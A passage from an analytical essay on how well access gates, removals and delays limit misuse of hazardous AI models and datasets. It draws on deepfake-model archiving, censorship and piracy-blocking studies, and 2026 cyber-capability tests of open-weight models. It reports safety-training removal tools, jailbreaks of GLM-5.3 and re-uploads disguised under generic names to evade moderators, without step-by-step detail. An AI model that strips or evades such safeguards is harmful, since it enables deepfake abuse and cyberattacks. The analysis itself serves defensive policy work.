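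These figures show that a withdrawal can fail almost completely, but they are a poor guide to gates on hazardous material. DukeMTMC's users were academics who published under their own names and had little reason to think they were doing anything wrong. Its makers had never asked people to identify themselves before downloading it, and its license allowed sharing. These users had almost no trouble finding a copy, trusting it and running it. The study also doesn't estimate how many papers would have used the data if it had stayed up, so the withdrawal may have put off some researchers.

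### Image models that Civitai removed

Civitai is a website for sharing image-generating models. Most of the uploads are adapters, small files that change what a larger model draws, and many make it draw a particular real person. People often use these to make sexual images of women without their consent. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) found almost 35,000 downloadable models of real people, nearly all on Civitai, with almost 15 million downloads since November 2022. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (Wagner and Cetinic, 2025) counted 33,804 adapters depicting real people on Civitai in January 2025, about 15% of the site's adapters.

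In May 2025, Civitai banned models of real people under pressure from payment processors. It deleted at least 50,000 of them, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. Volunteers had started saving copies earlier that month, when Civitai first hinted at new rules, and they worked faster after it announced the ban and a short grace period before deletion. The warning was fair to uploaders, but volunteers also learned from it how little time they had left to save copies.

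More than 5,000 of the models reappeared on Hugging Face under generic names such as "Test model", so searching the site for a celebrity's name would not have found them. People could find them only through a separate index that the volunteers had built. The reporter located them by combining that index with Wagner and Cetinic's list of deleted models.

The generic names hid the files from moderators. Hugging Face relies heavily on users to report bad uploads, and a user who sees an unlabeled file has no reason to report it. The names also hid the files from anyone who did not know about the index. The volunteers could have made the models easier to find by labeling them honestly, but they would have risked losing them again.

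Later research suggests that this kind of archive lasts. In *Monet*, Wang, Xu and Lin (2026) searched eight sites for image models openly advertised for purposes that the sites' rules prohibit or restrict, mostly sexual content. They found 997 models that Civitai had removed but people could still download through an index. They traced 3,820 archived files to Hugging Face, where only 424 accounts had uploaded them. About 80% of the repositories holding these files had no description or an empty one.

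Because of this concentration, moderators could remove thousands of files by acting against a few hundred accounts. Wang and colleagues recommend that sites share hashes of the models they remove, so that one site's deletion alerts the others. Exact matching would miss altered copies, and volunteers could open new accounts. Even so, this approach would take far less work than inspecting every file with a vague name.

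### How many people use the copies

None of these cases includes the most important number, which is how much removing the artifact reduced its use. Neither 404 Media nor Wang and colleagues report how often people downloaded the re-uploaded copies from Hugging Face.

The best evidence comes from an anonymous forum where people request fake sexual images of real people. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (Cui, Wu and Zhang, 2026) analyzes 41 days of its posts. Users had shared links to 1,451 sexual image models, and 98.7% of these led to a single archive, which the researchers left unnamed to avoid sending it more visitors. Of the models shared through it, 63% had disappeared from their original host at least once. An obscure index is no longer an obstacle for members of a forum like this, because somebody posts the link.

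Most people who wanted images lacked the skill to make them, so a small group of skilled users made images for the many who asked. Counting downloads would therefore understate the harm, since one person with a copy can make images for hundreds of others.

Closing a popular site does not necessarily reduce total activity. In spring 2025, a major deepfake pornography hub shut down within about a week of the US House passing a bill against nonconsensual intimate images. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) examined three other forums, using activity in each forum's other pornographic sections to estimate how much deepfake activity to expect without the two events. Posts and requests rose above that estimate on all three. However, one forum's rise began before either event, and the study did not measure whether the three forums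 gained as much as the closed site lost.

The share of harm that a gate or a removal still prevents once copies are loose is its residual friction. If use is a fair stand-in for harm, a simple formula gives a rough value:

residual friction = 1 − s × r

Here s is the share of the original use that went to artifacts with surviving copies, and r is the fraction of those users who still find and use a copy. Civitai deleted about 50,000 models, and at least 5,000 survived. If all the models were equally popular, s would be 0.1, and residual friction would be at least 90%. But volunteers probably saved the popular ones first. If the saved tenth had 60% of the downloads and all of their former users found and used a copy, residual friction would be 40%. If only a quarter of those users did, it would be 85%.

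The 60% and the quarter are invented, but they show that we can't learn much from counting surviving copies unless we know who can reach them. The formula also leaves out people who make a new model when they can't find a deleted one, so the true figure is lower. Hawkins and colleagues report that someone with a powerful home computer can make a new model of a person in about 15 minutes from as few as 20 images.

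For DukeMTMC, s and r were probably both close to one among the researchers who wanted the data, so residual friction was close to zero. For LLaMA, r was low on March 3, when a user needed a torrent, a powerful graphics card and some engineering skill, but much higher by the end of the month among people comfortable with a command line. An estimate of residual friction therefore needs a date, and one from the first week after a leak will usually be too high for later months.

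## Whom a leaky gate still stops

After a leak, a gate's value depends on how many would-be users still find a copy and get it working. Nobody seems to have measured this for a hazardous AI artifact, but researchers have measured how people respond to other leaky barriers, such as internet censorship and blocks on piracy websites. A simple model of friction helps show which of their findings apply to AI.

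### A model of who gives up

Suppose each would-be misuser values the artifact at v, the hours of trouble they would accept to get it. Let c be the hours of trouble it would actually take. This includes time spent searching, installing and learning, as well as risks such as prosecution, embarrassment or malware, counted as the hours of extra work the person would do to avoid them. The person goes ahead only if v is greater than c.

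Let c₀ be the cost if the artifact never had a gate, and c₁ the cost if it had a gate that leaked. Usually c₁ is higher, because a leaked copy is harder to find and trust than an official one. The leaked gate still stops people whose v lies between c₀ and c₁. People with a lower v would not have bothered even without a gate, and people with a higher v will use the leaked copy. If F(c) is the share of would-be misusers whose v is no more than c, then:

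share of misusers still stopped = [F(c₁) − F(c₀)] / [1 − F(c₀)]

If all misusers did equal harm, the gate's residual friction would be the share of them it still stops. A small obstacle, popularly called a "trivial inconvenience", can stop many people if most of them only mildly want the artifact. Companies profit from such obstacles when they advertise mail-in rebates, because many buyers never send in the form.

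Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10,000 people want to misuse an artifact. Of these, 9,000 are casual, and the most time each would spend getting it ranges evenly from 0 to 10 hours. The other 1,000 are determined, and their limits range evenly from 0 to 100 hours. Getting the artifact takes 1 hour if there is no gate and 6 hours if there is a gate but the artifact has leaked. Without a gate, 8,100 casual and 990 determined misusers go ahead. With a leaky gate, 3,600 casual and 940 determined misusers do.

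The leaked gate stops half of the people who would have gone ahead, but only 5% of the determined ones. If a determined misuser does 100 times as much harm as a casual one, the gate prevents only about 9% of the harm. The 50 determined people who give up account for slightly more than half of that reduction, even though 4,500 casual misusers also give up. For a hazardous artifact, it therefore matters a great deal whether more than a few determined people are close to giving up.

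### Censorship that people can evade

China's Great Firewall blocks many foreign websites, but people can get around it with a virtual private network (VPN), which routes their traffic through a computer abroad. In *Censored*, Margaret Roberts (2018) argues that censorship people can evade is still useful to a government because it works like a tax. Getting some information takes more time, money and inconvenience, and most people then read something else.

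Roberts distinguishes this friction from fear, which relies on punishment, and from flooding, which buries a topic under distracting posts. Part of the evidence for friction is a 2015 survey of urban residents in China. About 60% had ever used the internet, and 52% of those knew that the firewall existed and could be evaded. That is about 31% of everyone surveyed, but only 5% had ever evaded the firewall, so roughly five out of six people who knew they could get around it had never done so. Asked why, people mostly said that it was inconvenient, that they didn't know how, or that they had no reason to, rather than that they feared punishment.

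A survey cannot show what those people would have done without the firewall. Roberts gets closer to an answer by looking at weekends, when fewer moderators work for Chinese social media sites. Posts written on a Friday stay up longer, and discussion of sensitive events lasts longer when they happen at a weekend. Moderators' working hours have nothing to do with how much people care about an event, so this is fairly good evidence that deleting posts reduces discussion.

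Roberts also compares 2014 Twitter use in mainland China, where the government blocked the site, with use in Hong Kong, where it didn't. About 1.7% of internet users in Hong Kong posted on Twitter each day, compared with a small fraction of 1% in the mainland. But mainland users also had Weibo, a similar Chinese service, so the block probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

Friction works less well when people notice it. In one of Roberts's experiments, some of the people who tried to read an online article saw a page saying it was blocked, and they were more likely to keep looking for information on the topic. In Farrell's interview *China is weaponizing online distraction*, Roberts describes friction as a way to reroute users without making the censorship obvious.

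A leaky gate also works less well when the government suddenly blocks something people already use. Stanford APARC's *China’s Great Firewall Is Built on Friction-based Censorship, Says Margaret Roberts* describes a jump in VPN downloads after the government blocked Instagram in September 2014. Most of the new VPN users wanted entertainment, but they soon began exploring banned political sites too. About half of the people who posted to Instagram from the mainland kept posting after the block. Downloads also jumped after the Tianjin chemical explosion of 2015, when people wanted news they couldn't get at home.

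Gates on AI models are usually easy to notice because developers and websites tend to announce them, as Anthropic did with Mythos and Civitai did with its ban. So Roberts's results probably overstate what a well-publicized gate can do. They apply better when an artifact is obscure, or when its developer never mentions the dangerous part of it.

### Free tools for Beijing students

We overestimate a barrier's effect if we count people who did not want what was behind it. Chen and Yang tested for this with an experiment in *The Impact of Media Censorship* (2018; published in the *American Economic Review* in 2019). They recruited 1,807 undergraduates at two universities in Beijing and set aside the 331 who already had a tool for evading the firewall. They then chose two-thirds of the others at random and gave them free access to a fast tool for 18 months. It normally cost $25 a month and took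 less than a minute to set up.

Only 55% of the students who received just the free tool ever activated it. They hadn't simply missed the message, since 86% of students who won a free video subscription, delivered the same way, activated it within a week. Among the students who used the tool actively, fewer than 5% regularly read foreign news sites. Knowing that their visits were logged could have put some students off political news, but the log doesn't seem to have made them very cautious, since most visited pornography sites at least once.

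The experiment cut the model's c almost to zero and hardly changed how much foreign news the students read, so for most of them the v of foreign news must also have been close to zero. Other sites had a higher v. Active users who had received only the tool spent about 79 minutes a day on foreign websites, mostly on non-news sites, led by Google, YouTube, Facebook and Twitter. The firewall's friction had probably kept many of them from sites they liked, but it had little to do with why they weren't reading foreign newspapers.

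The same problem makes it easy to overestimate AI gates. If a gated model is rarely misused, the gate may be working, or few people may want to misuse the model. A developer could tell these explanations apart by removing the gate for a random group of people. Doing this with a dangerous model would be irresponsible, but a developer could run the experiment on a harmless model with the same kind of gate.

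Demand can also rise. Chen and Yang sent some of the students newsletters about blocked news sites and then four quizzes that paid $2.50 for an answer available on the Chinese edition of the *New York Times*. The newsletters alone had little effect on reading. The quizzes got students to visit the site, and those students kept reading it after the payments stopped. By the end, about 23% of the students who had received both the tool and the encouragement paid to keep their access. A widely shared demonstration of what a leaked model can do might similarly raise demand for it, and the same friction would then stop fewer people.

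### Blocking one piracy site or many

The closest parallel to a leaked model or dataset is a film that stays online after a court orders internet providers to block some of the sites that lead to it. *The Effect of Piracy Website Blocking on Consumer Behavior* (Danaher, Hersh and colleagues, 2020) covers three rounds of such blocks in the United Kingdom. Providers blocked The Pirate Bay, then the country's most popular piracy site, in May 2012, followed by 19 more sites in November 2013 and another 53 in November 2014.

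The researchers used data from a company that records the websites its volunteers visit. The 2014 data covered 24,620 people over seven months. Everyone faced the same blocks, so with no control group, the researchers compared people who had often used the blocked sites with people who had rarely or never used them. If the blocks had an effect, the heavy users' behavior should have changed more.

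| Round | Visits to the blocked sites | Other piracy | Paid legal streaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Pirate Bay, 2012 | Fell by 80% to 95% | Visits to other torrent sites rose, as did visits to VPN sites | No lasting rise |
| 19 sites, 2013 | Fell by 80% to 90% | Visits to file-storage sites fell, but visits to torrent sites did not | Rose by about 8% |
| 53 sites, 2014 | Fell by 88% | Visits to other piracy sites fell | Rose by 7% to 12% |

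When providers blocked only The Pirate Bay, its users moved to sites they already knew. When providers blocked many sites, users had to find an unfamiliar one, learn how it worked and decide whether to trust it, and some paid for a legal service instead. Danaher and colleagues considered whether a large round of blocks had instead frightened people by suggesting tougher enforcement. But fear should also have reduced visits to torrent sites in 2013, and visits fell only at file-storage sites, which some of the blocked sites had linked to. This fits the added difficulty of searching better than fear.

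The study followed people for only three months after each round, and they may have found new piracy sites later. Visits to unblocked piracy sites were already falling before the 2014 blocks, and the researchers make no claim about the size of that effect. Their research program receives unrestricted gifts from the Motion Picture Association of America, although they report no outside control over the work.

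For AI, the study suggests that gating one model, like blocking The Pirate Bay, does little if people already know of an equivalent. Friction should be greater if every developer of a comparable model has a gate, and if sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub remove copies at about the same time. Sharing hashes of removed models would help sites do this.

Film pirates also had a cheap, legal substitute, which misusers often lack. A Netflix subscription in the UK cost £6.99 to £9.99 a month and offered much of what they wanted. Someone who wants a model's help breaking into a hospital has no legal service to switch to, so they may accept more trouble than a film pirate would.

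### Evidence from AI models

I found no comparison of a model's downloads before and after its developer adds a gate, with similar ungated models used to account for general trends. That would be the obvious test of the gate's effect. I also found no count of how many people start an access form and abandon it.

The large studies of Hugging Face were not designed to answer this question. Longpre and colleagues had annotators record whether popular models had a gate, but not when it was added or how downloads changed. *Learning From the Best* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used 31 features, including documentation length and number of files, to predict the popularity of 66,909 models. Gating was not one of the features, and the researchers had meant to exclude gated models.

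Download counts would be an imperfect measure anyway. *The ATOM Report* (2026), which tracks the use of open language models, notes that bots, automated tests and repeated downloads inflate them. A company that downloads a model once and runs it for thousands of customers adds only one download to the count. A gate might cut the count sharply by breaking automated tests, without stopping any misusers. The number of people who go on to use the model would be a better measure, but no website can measure that.

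Without measurements, people have relied on judgment. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) calls gates on downloadable systems unreliable because researchers share files and passwords with their colleagues, but says a gate "still creates barriers to sharing the model". This is plausible, but it gives no estimate of how many people those barriers stop.

The closest thing to evidence comes from models that never had a gate. Developers of open-weight models usually train them to refuse harmful requests, but other people remove that training and publish the altered models. For *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), 10a Labs searched Hugging Face for these models and GitHub for applications that use them. It found 1,643 such applications and classified 25% as explicitly malicious.

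New applications rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month in late 2025. Growth sped up in mid-2025, as it became easy to fetch and run a model with one command, but the supply of altered models didn't surge until November. One family of models, which developers could get this way by default, was behind 30% of the applications. People seem to have chosen the models that were easiest to get, as the threshold model predicts.

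This is still weak evidence about gates. Interest in AI applications of every kind was growing in 2025, and 10a Labs did not compare these applications with ordinary ones. It also relied on a language model to sort the applications. All the altered models were open to anyone, so the study shows that convenience affects which models people use, but not how many people would have given up if the models had been harder to get.

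### Determined people who lack skill

Critics of friction can accept all of this and still object that it concerns the wrong people, because someone who gives up on a film after an hour of searching would not have attacked a power grid anyway. In the example, the leaked gate stopped 5% of determined misusers, but critics would say the true figure for terrorists or professional criminals is closer to zero.

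Defenders of gates reply that determined people may still be unable to get the artifact. The example assumed that everyone needed the same number of hours. Suppose instead that 700 of the 1,000 determined misusers have little technical skill and need ten times as long, which is 10 hours without a gate and 60 hours after a leak. Now 927 people go ahead without a gate and 562 after a leak. The gate stops 39% of those who would otherwise go ahead, even though they want the artifact as much as before.

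Two results support this reply, the first from 10a Labs. Until late 2025, removing a model's safety training took a working knowledge of how language models process text. Then someone released a free tool that did it with one command. People published about 89 newly altered models a month before the tool and about 338 a month in the four and a half months after it. Over those months, the number of people who had ever published one rose from about 640 to more than 1,055. That is about 92 new publishers a month, up from about 29 before the tool, so many people had probably wanted to do this but lacked the skill or patience.

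The tool explains only part of the rise. It accounted for a little over half of the new models, which leaves about 150 a month made in other ways, well above the earlier 89. The growing supply of open-weight models may also have contributed. Most of these publishers were probably hobbyists, and people planning serious violence may be more persistent.

The piracy study also offers some support, because the heaviest pirates moved toward legal streaming more than light users did. Before providers blocked a group of piracy sites, the 122 heaviest users in the 2014 data visited those sites about 85 times a month. After the block, their visits to other piracy sites fell from about 179 a month to 62. Part of this drop would have happened anyway, because people with an unusually busy few months tend to return to their normal habits. And although these users wanted free films a great deal, they were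 not necessarily ready to go to prison.

A weakness of the reply is that unskilled people can get help. On the forum where people request fake sexual images, a few skilled users serve everyone else. If one person writes a good tutorial for a leaked model, the time an unskilled misuser needs might fall from 60 hours to 15. In the example, 877 determined people would then go ahead, and the gate would stop only about 5% of those who would have gone ahead without it. Friction can hold back unskilled people for as long as nobody helps them, so it should last longest for artifacts that few skilled people want to share. That is more likely for something widely feared, such as a model that helps design viruses, than for a chatbot.

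Some of the people who might do catastrophic harm, such as government hackers, have both skill and patience. Friction will do almost nothing against them, because a team with a budget can easily find and run a leaked copy. A gate could still hinder them if it delays the leak itself.

### AI agents and small obstacles

An AI agent is a model that carries out a task in several steps, such as searching the web, downloading a file, running it and fixing errors. Someone who wants to misuse a leaked model can ask an agent to find it and get it working. If the agent does in minutes what used to take a person hours, the obstacles that stop casual and unskilled people may disappear.

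The example shows how much this could matter. Suppose that an agent cuts the time everyone needs by 90%.

| Assumption | Casual misusers who go ahead: no gate | Casual: after a leak | Determined misusers who go ahead: no gate | Determined: after a leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone has the skill | 8,100 | 3,600 | 990 | 940 |
| 700 of the determined lack skill | 8,100 | 3,600 | 927 | 562 |
| 700 lack skill, and an agent saves 90% of the time | 8,910 | 8,460 | 993 | 956 |

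With the agent, the leaked gate stops only about 5% of casual misusers and 4% of determined ones. The agent weakens the gate by speeding up searches and making up for missing skill.

No study found so far measures how much agents reduce the effort of getting gated or leaked artifacts, so the evidence as of late 2026 is indirect. The strongest evidence is probably the one-command tool for removing safety training. It was ordinary software, not an agent, but it did what people expect agents to do. It let anyone do a job that had required specialists, and output nearly quadrupled. Agents also seem capable enough for this kind of work. Cathedral's agent got into Anthropic's internal systems in under 12 hours, which is much harder than following a torrent link and installing a program. But security researchers directed that agent, so the result doesn't show what a novice could do with one.

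There is also reason to think that some friction will survive, because an agent does not remove the risk of prosecution, and a file from a stranger can still contain malware. Suppose that these worries account for 2 of the 5 extra hours of effort that casual misusers face after a leak, and that the agent cuts everything else by 90%. The effort after a leak would then be 2.4 hours, and the gate would still stop about 23% of the casual misusers who would otherwise go ahead. That is less than half of the original 56%, but much more than 5%.

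How far this helps depends on what puts people off. Roberts found that people who had never evaded the firewall mostly blamed inconvenience or not knowing how, and seldom fear. An agent removes the first two obstacles. But Chinese internet users ran little risk of punishment, whereas someone who downloads a model to commit a crime has more to fear. A gate backed by a real chance of prosecution should therefore keep more of its friction than one that is only inconvenient.

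Agents on a company's servers also create a record of requests that the company can see, and its model may refuse to help. A misuser can avoid this by running an altered model at home, but 10a Labs found that the most common altered models were small, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, because these run on ordinary computers. Such models are probably worse at long tasks than hosted ones. This weakness protects the gate only for a while, since small models keep improving and a misuser may need an agent to succeed only once.

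Agents also cannot make people want to do harm. Almost half of the Beijing students never activated a free tool that took a minute to set up, and many of the people a gate seems to stop may also be uninterested. Easier access mainly affects people who already want the artifact and are close to giving up, the same people that friction was keeping out.

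## What delay is worth

Even a government hacking team that friction can't stop has to wait until the model or dataset leaks or a rival developer publishes an equivalent. That delay is most of the protection a gate can provide against skilled and patient misusers, and its value depends on what changes in the meantime.

### Prevented harm and postponed harm

Some misuse does new harm for as long as people have the tool. On a forum where users request fake sexual images, every month of access adds victims, so a gate that keeps a new image model off the forum for six months prevents most of the harm the model would have done in that time. Other misuse happens once. If a gang plans to attack a particular hospital as soon as it has a good enough model, a six-month delay only postpones the attack, and the hospital loses just as much unless something else has changed.

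So delaying the gang prevents harm only if something changes while it waits. The hospital may repair its systems, or the gang may break up or get caught. The material can also go stale, as a list of security holes does when people close the holes. A rough formula combines these effects:

share of harm prevented = 1 − u × w

Here u is the share of the original damage that an attack could still do after the delay, and w is the share of would-be attackers who still intend to attack. Suppose, with invented numbers, that hard-working defenders halve the possible damage every six months and that 2% of attackers drop out each month. A five-month delay then prevents about 49% of the harm. If the defenders do nothing, it prevents about 10%, and even a full year prevents only 21%, so how defenders use a delay can matter more than how long it lasts.

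### Toner's adaptation buffer

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner argues that permanent restriction, which would avoid the need to hurry, can't work. She starts by observing that the world's best model costs more to train every year, but the cost of matching a given level of performance falls quickly once someone has reached it. She estimates that a task that needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a good gaming laptop only a couple of years later.

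Terrorists need only a model good enough to help a novice attack a power grid, say, and that level stays the same while its price drops. A government that wanted to keep such a model from them forever would have to watch a few large computing clusters at first, then many small ones, and eventually home computers, and its controls would become more invasive and less effective every year. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needed less and less uranium, until anyone with enough land had to be under scrutiny because of the traces in the soil.

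Toner's alternative is to use the adaptation buffer, the time before a capability becomes widely available, to build defenses. In cybersecurity, that could mean training the operators of power and water systems, building the newest models into defensive software, and planning how to recover from a large attack. Toner thinks that developers can lengthen the buffer by keeping their newest models private for a while, and that researchers can lengthen it by forecasting dangerous capabilities earlier, so that defensive work starts sooner.

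*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, makes the opposing case. They propose tracking advanced chips, securing the weights of dangerous models, and building safeguards into AI systems. They think some capabilities favor attackers so strongly that defenders won't catch up, for example in biology, where a virus can spread faster than people can make a treatment.

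If they are right about a particular capability, its buffer will run out with little improvement in defenses. That would strengthen the case for long restriction, but it wouldn't make restriction feasible. The two sides therefore disagree about whether defenses can improve in time and how fast the capability gets cheaper. Toner's trends mainly concern computing. A model that depends on scarce laboratory data, like the data Bloomfield and colleagues want to protect, may not get cheaper at the same rate.

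Toner concedes that a buffer may be too short to use, that someone may find a technique that suddenly makes already released models much better at hacking, and that several threats may arrive at once. Toner also suspects that many people who call for nonproliferation would be content with a delay of a year or two. If so, the practical disagreement is smaller than it sounds.

Others prefer resilience so strongly that they think gates hold defenders back. Z.ai, the Chinese company behind the GLM series of open-weight models, argued that small security teams and open-source developers should have advanced defensive tools too, Baptista and Chen reported. Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, says that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos, of the nonprofit SaferAI, called this overstated in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety,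 it didn't*, because hospitals can't change their tactics in a week as a ransomware gang can. Delangue's argument works best for defenses that update automatically, and Papadatos's for places like hospitals, where every change takes planning.

### How far open-weight models trail

A rival's open release ends the delay, so the lag of open-weight models behind closed ones limits most buffers. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, measured this lag for hacking skills in July 2026. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with earlier closed models.

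AISI first gave the models 70 short tasks, ranging from problems for people with a technical background but little security experience to problems for experts with ten years of it. Each model had five attempts at each task. AISI also tested whether the models could carry out a whole attack on a simulated company network. Attacking the main network, The Last Ones, takes 32 steps across about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Each model tried it ten times.

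| Open-weight model | Test | Closest closed model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 70 short tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Simulated networks | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 70 short tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | The Last Ones | Worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |

AISI put the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. Its American counterpart, CAISI, also matched GLM-5.2's hacking skills to those of Opus 4.6, which is four months older. AISI trusts its short-task results more because it had only a few simulated networks, which also had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. The true lag may be slightly shorter, since AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open models.

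The biggest caveat is that the closed models in the table all date from February 2026 or earlier, so they don't include Mythos Preview. In April, Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps AISI had seen, and AISI warned that its result did not predict whether open models would match them. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. Open models could take longer to match a jump of that size.

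For a few weeks it looked as if it would. In July, UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) ranks it ahead of GLM-5.2 but well behind the leading models. On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, against step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the best American models. The institutes also gave it 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser. It never built an attack that let the attacker run any code they chose, while the best models did so for 20 of the 41 on average.

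Z.ai then announced GLM-5.3 in August. The company had trained it specifically to find vulnerabilities, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), and gave selected security partners access first. It published the weights two weeks later, *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports. Anthropic's researchers then found that GLM-5.3 was close to Mythos Preview at building exploits (programs that use a vulnerability), according to Abdullahi's *Anthropic Finds GLM-5.3 Nears Mythos Preview in Exploit Tests* (2026). By that measure, GLM-5.3 lagged Mythos Preview by a little under five months.

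Other tests are less clear. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used Epoch AI's combined index of hacking tests and placed GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. Counting back from GLM-5.3's release in August gives February, before Mythos Preview. But on October 23, *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) described the same result as matching closed models "from 6-7 months ago", and counting back from that date gives roughly the time Mythos Preview appeared. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reported that in separate tests by the security firm Irregular, GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result Irregular had seen from an open model but still behind the leading closed ones.

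The lag also depends on what rivals choose to publish. In October, Moonshot removed hacking-related data from the training of its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, so that releasing its weights would not push the limits of what any model can do. The model scored 81.0% on the company's own test, against 90.5% for a version trained without such precautions, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). It still beat its predecessor. But Z.ai had already published GLM-5.3, so Moonshot's restraint could do little on its own.

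### How the lag limits a gate

The formula for the leak rate can show how much delay the lag leaves. With λ for the leak rate per year, the chance that a gate has not leaked by time t is exp(−λt). If a rival publishes an equivalent after T years, the delay ends at the leak or at T, whichever comes first. Adding up the chance that the gate is still holding, from the start until T, gives the average delay:

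average delay = (1 − exp(−λT)) / λ

| Leak rate | Average delay if a rival publishes after 5 months | Average delay if a rival publishes after 3 years |
|---|---|---|
| 52 a year | 1 week | 1 week |
| 2 a year | 3.4 months | 6 months |
| 0.25 a year | 4.7 months | 25 months |

A developer who works hard to cut the leak rate from 2 a year to 0.25 gains only about six weeks of delay if rivals are five months behind, but about 19 months if they are three years behind. When rivals are close behind, a decent gate provides most of the available delay, and defenders would probably gain more from using the time well than from tightening the gate. But a gate as leaky as LLaMA's provides almost nothing in either case, apart from the friction that survives the leak.

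### Project Glasswing as a test

Project Glasswing comes closest to a deliberate attempt to use a buffer. It gave chosen defenders a head start with Mythos Preview. CFR's *Six Reasons Claude Mythos Is an Inflection Point* lists Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase among the partners.

They found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software by Anthropic's count, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). Epoch AI found that the number of serious vulnerabilities that 21 notable organizations recorded publicly was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, said that in under three weeks models like Mythos Preview had done the equivalent of a year's penetration testing, in which hired experts try to break into a client's systems.

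Mythos Preview may not be the only reason for Glasswing's results. Glasswing came with up to $100 million in free use of Anthropic's models, and Epoch AI points out that older models might have found many of the same vulnerabilities with the same budget. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, had already used several AI tools on it. Mythos Preview then found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms.

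It matters a lot for judging the gate whether the holes were found because of the model's ability or the money spent on the search, though it hardly matters to the companies that repaired their software. If publicly available models could find the same holes, attackers could have found them too, and withholding Mythos Preview did little to stop them. Mythos Preview was better at building working exploits and at telling real vulnerabilities from false alarms, so the gate probably slowed attackers more at those tasks than at finding holes.

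Finding a security hole also protects nobody until people install the fix. Ellis (2026), in *Offense Scales with Compute. Defense Scales with Committees*, describes an airport computer that still runs Windows XP because nobody has updated another program that depends on it. The person responsible for that computer usually has to wait for a committee to approve a change, while an attacker with an AI model does not. Five extra months may therefore do nothing to protect machines like this.

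A repair can even help attackers for a while, because it shows them where the flaw was. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, gave GLM-5.3 the fixes that Mozilla had published for its Firefox browser but not yet delivered to users. With about $1,000 of computing, the model turned such fixes into attacks that could read files on the computer of anyone who visited a malicious web page. The model succeeded against six recent Firefox releases. A program like Glasswing produces thousands of fixes, so it works best if users receive them quickly and before a similar model is public.

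By late August, one was public. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts. None of those techniques worked on Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic sells a competing product and its staff designed the comparison, but AISI also found that safeguards barely hindered its tests of earlier open models.

### Lambert's criticism

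In April, the researcher Nathan Lambert argued that people had exaggerated the danger of open models. In *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, published in the newsletter Interconnects, Lambert called the delay before open models catch up a "total blessing" but made two objections to the alarm. The first was that running a model like Mythos would cost too much for most attackers. Lambert guessed that it might have 8 trillion parameters and need about 100 high-end processors, at about $10,000 a day. Lambert also objected that nobody should have to rely on a single private company to secure the world's essential software.

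The cost objection held for only a few months. GLM-5.3 has 320 billion parameters, about one twenty-fifth of Lambert's guess for Mythos. Lambert warned that the guess may be far too high, but a smaller, cheaper model reaching a similar level is what we would expect if Toner is right. AISI saw the same pattern in its tests. On short tasks that both models solved every time, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12.

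The objection about relying on one company has held up better. Saxe complained in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that the authorities had kept the best model from defenders just as strong open models became available to attackers. Companies outside Glasswing still benefit when a partner fixes widely used software, such as a browser. But nobody in the program was looking for holes in a small hospital's own systems, so the hospital's u would have stayed close to 1.

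In early October, Lambert went further and wrote that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had released Mythos with open weights in April. GLM-5.3 had been public for over a month, and little seemed to have changed. "Black October", a wave of serious vulnerability disclosures in widely used software, followed a few weeks later. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stood by the claim but was now nervous about it, and conceded that "fine" understated the turbulence ahead.

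A quiet September is poor evidence for Lambert's claim, because defenders had had almost five months by then and the calm may show that the buffer worked. An open release in April would have given them no time. The surge of disclosures in Black October is also poor evidence against the claim, because it partly reflects defenders finding and reporting holes. *Cybersecurity Monday* (Nanos, Cloutier and colleagues, 2026) lists many incidents from the weeks before November 30, including a loss of $6.34 billion at the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, but the list doesn't show how many of the attackers used an open model or would have failed without one.

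### Withheld findings about encryption

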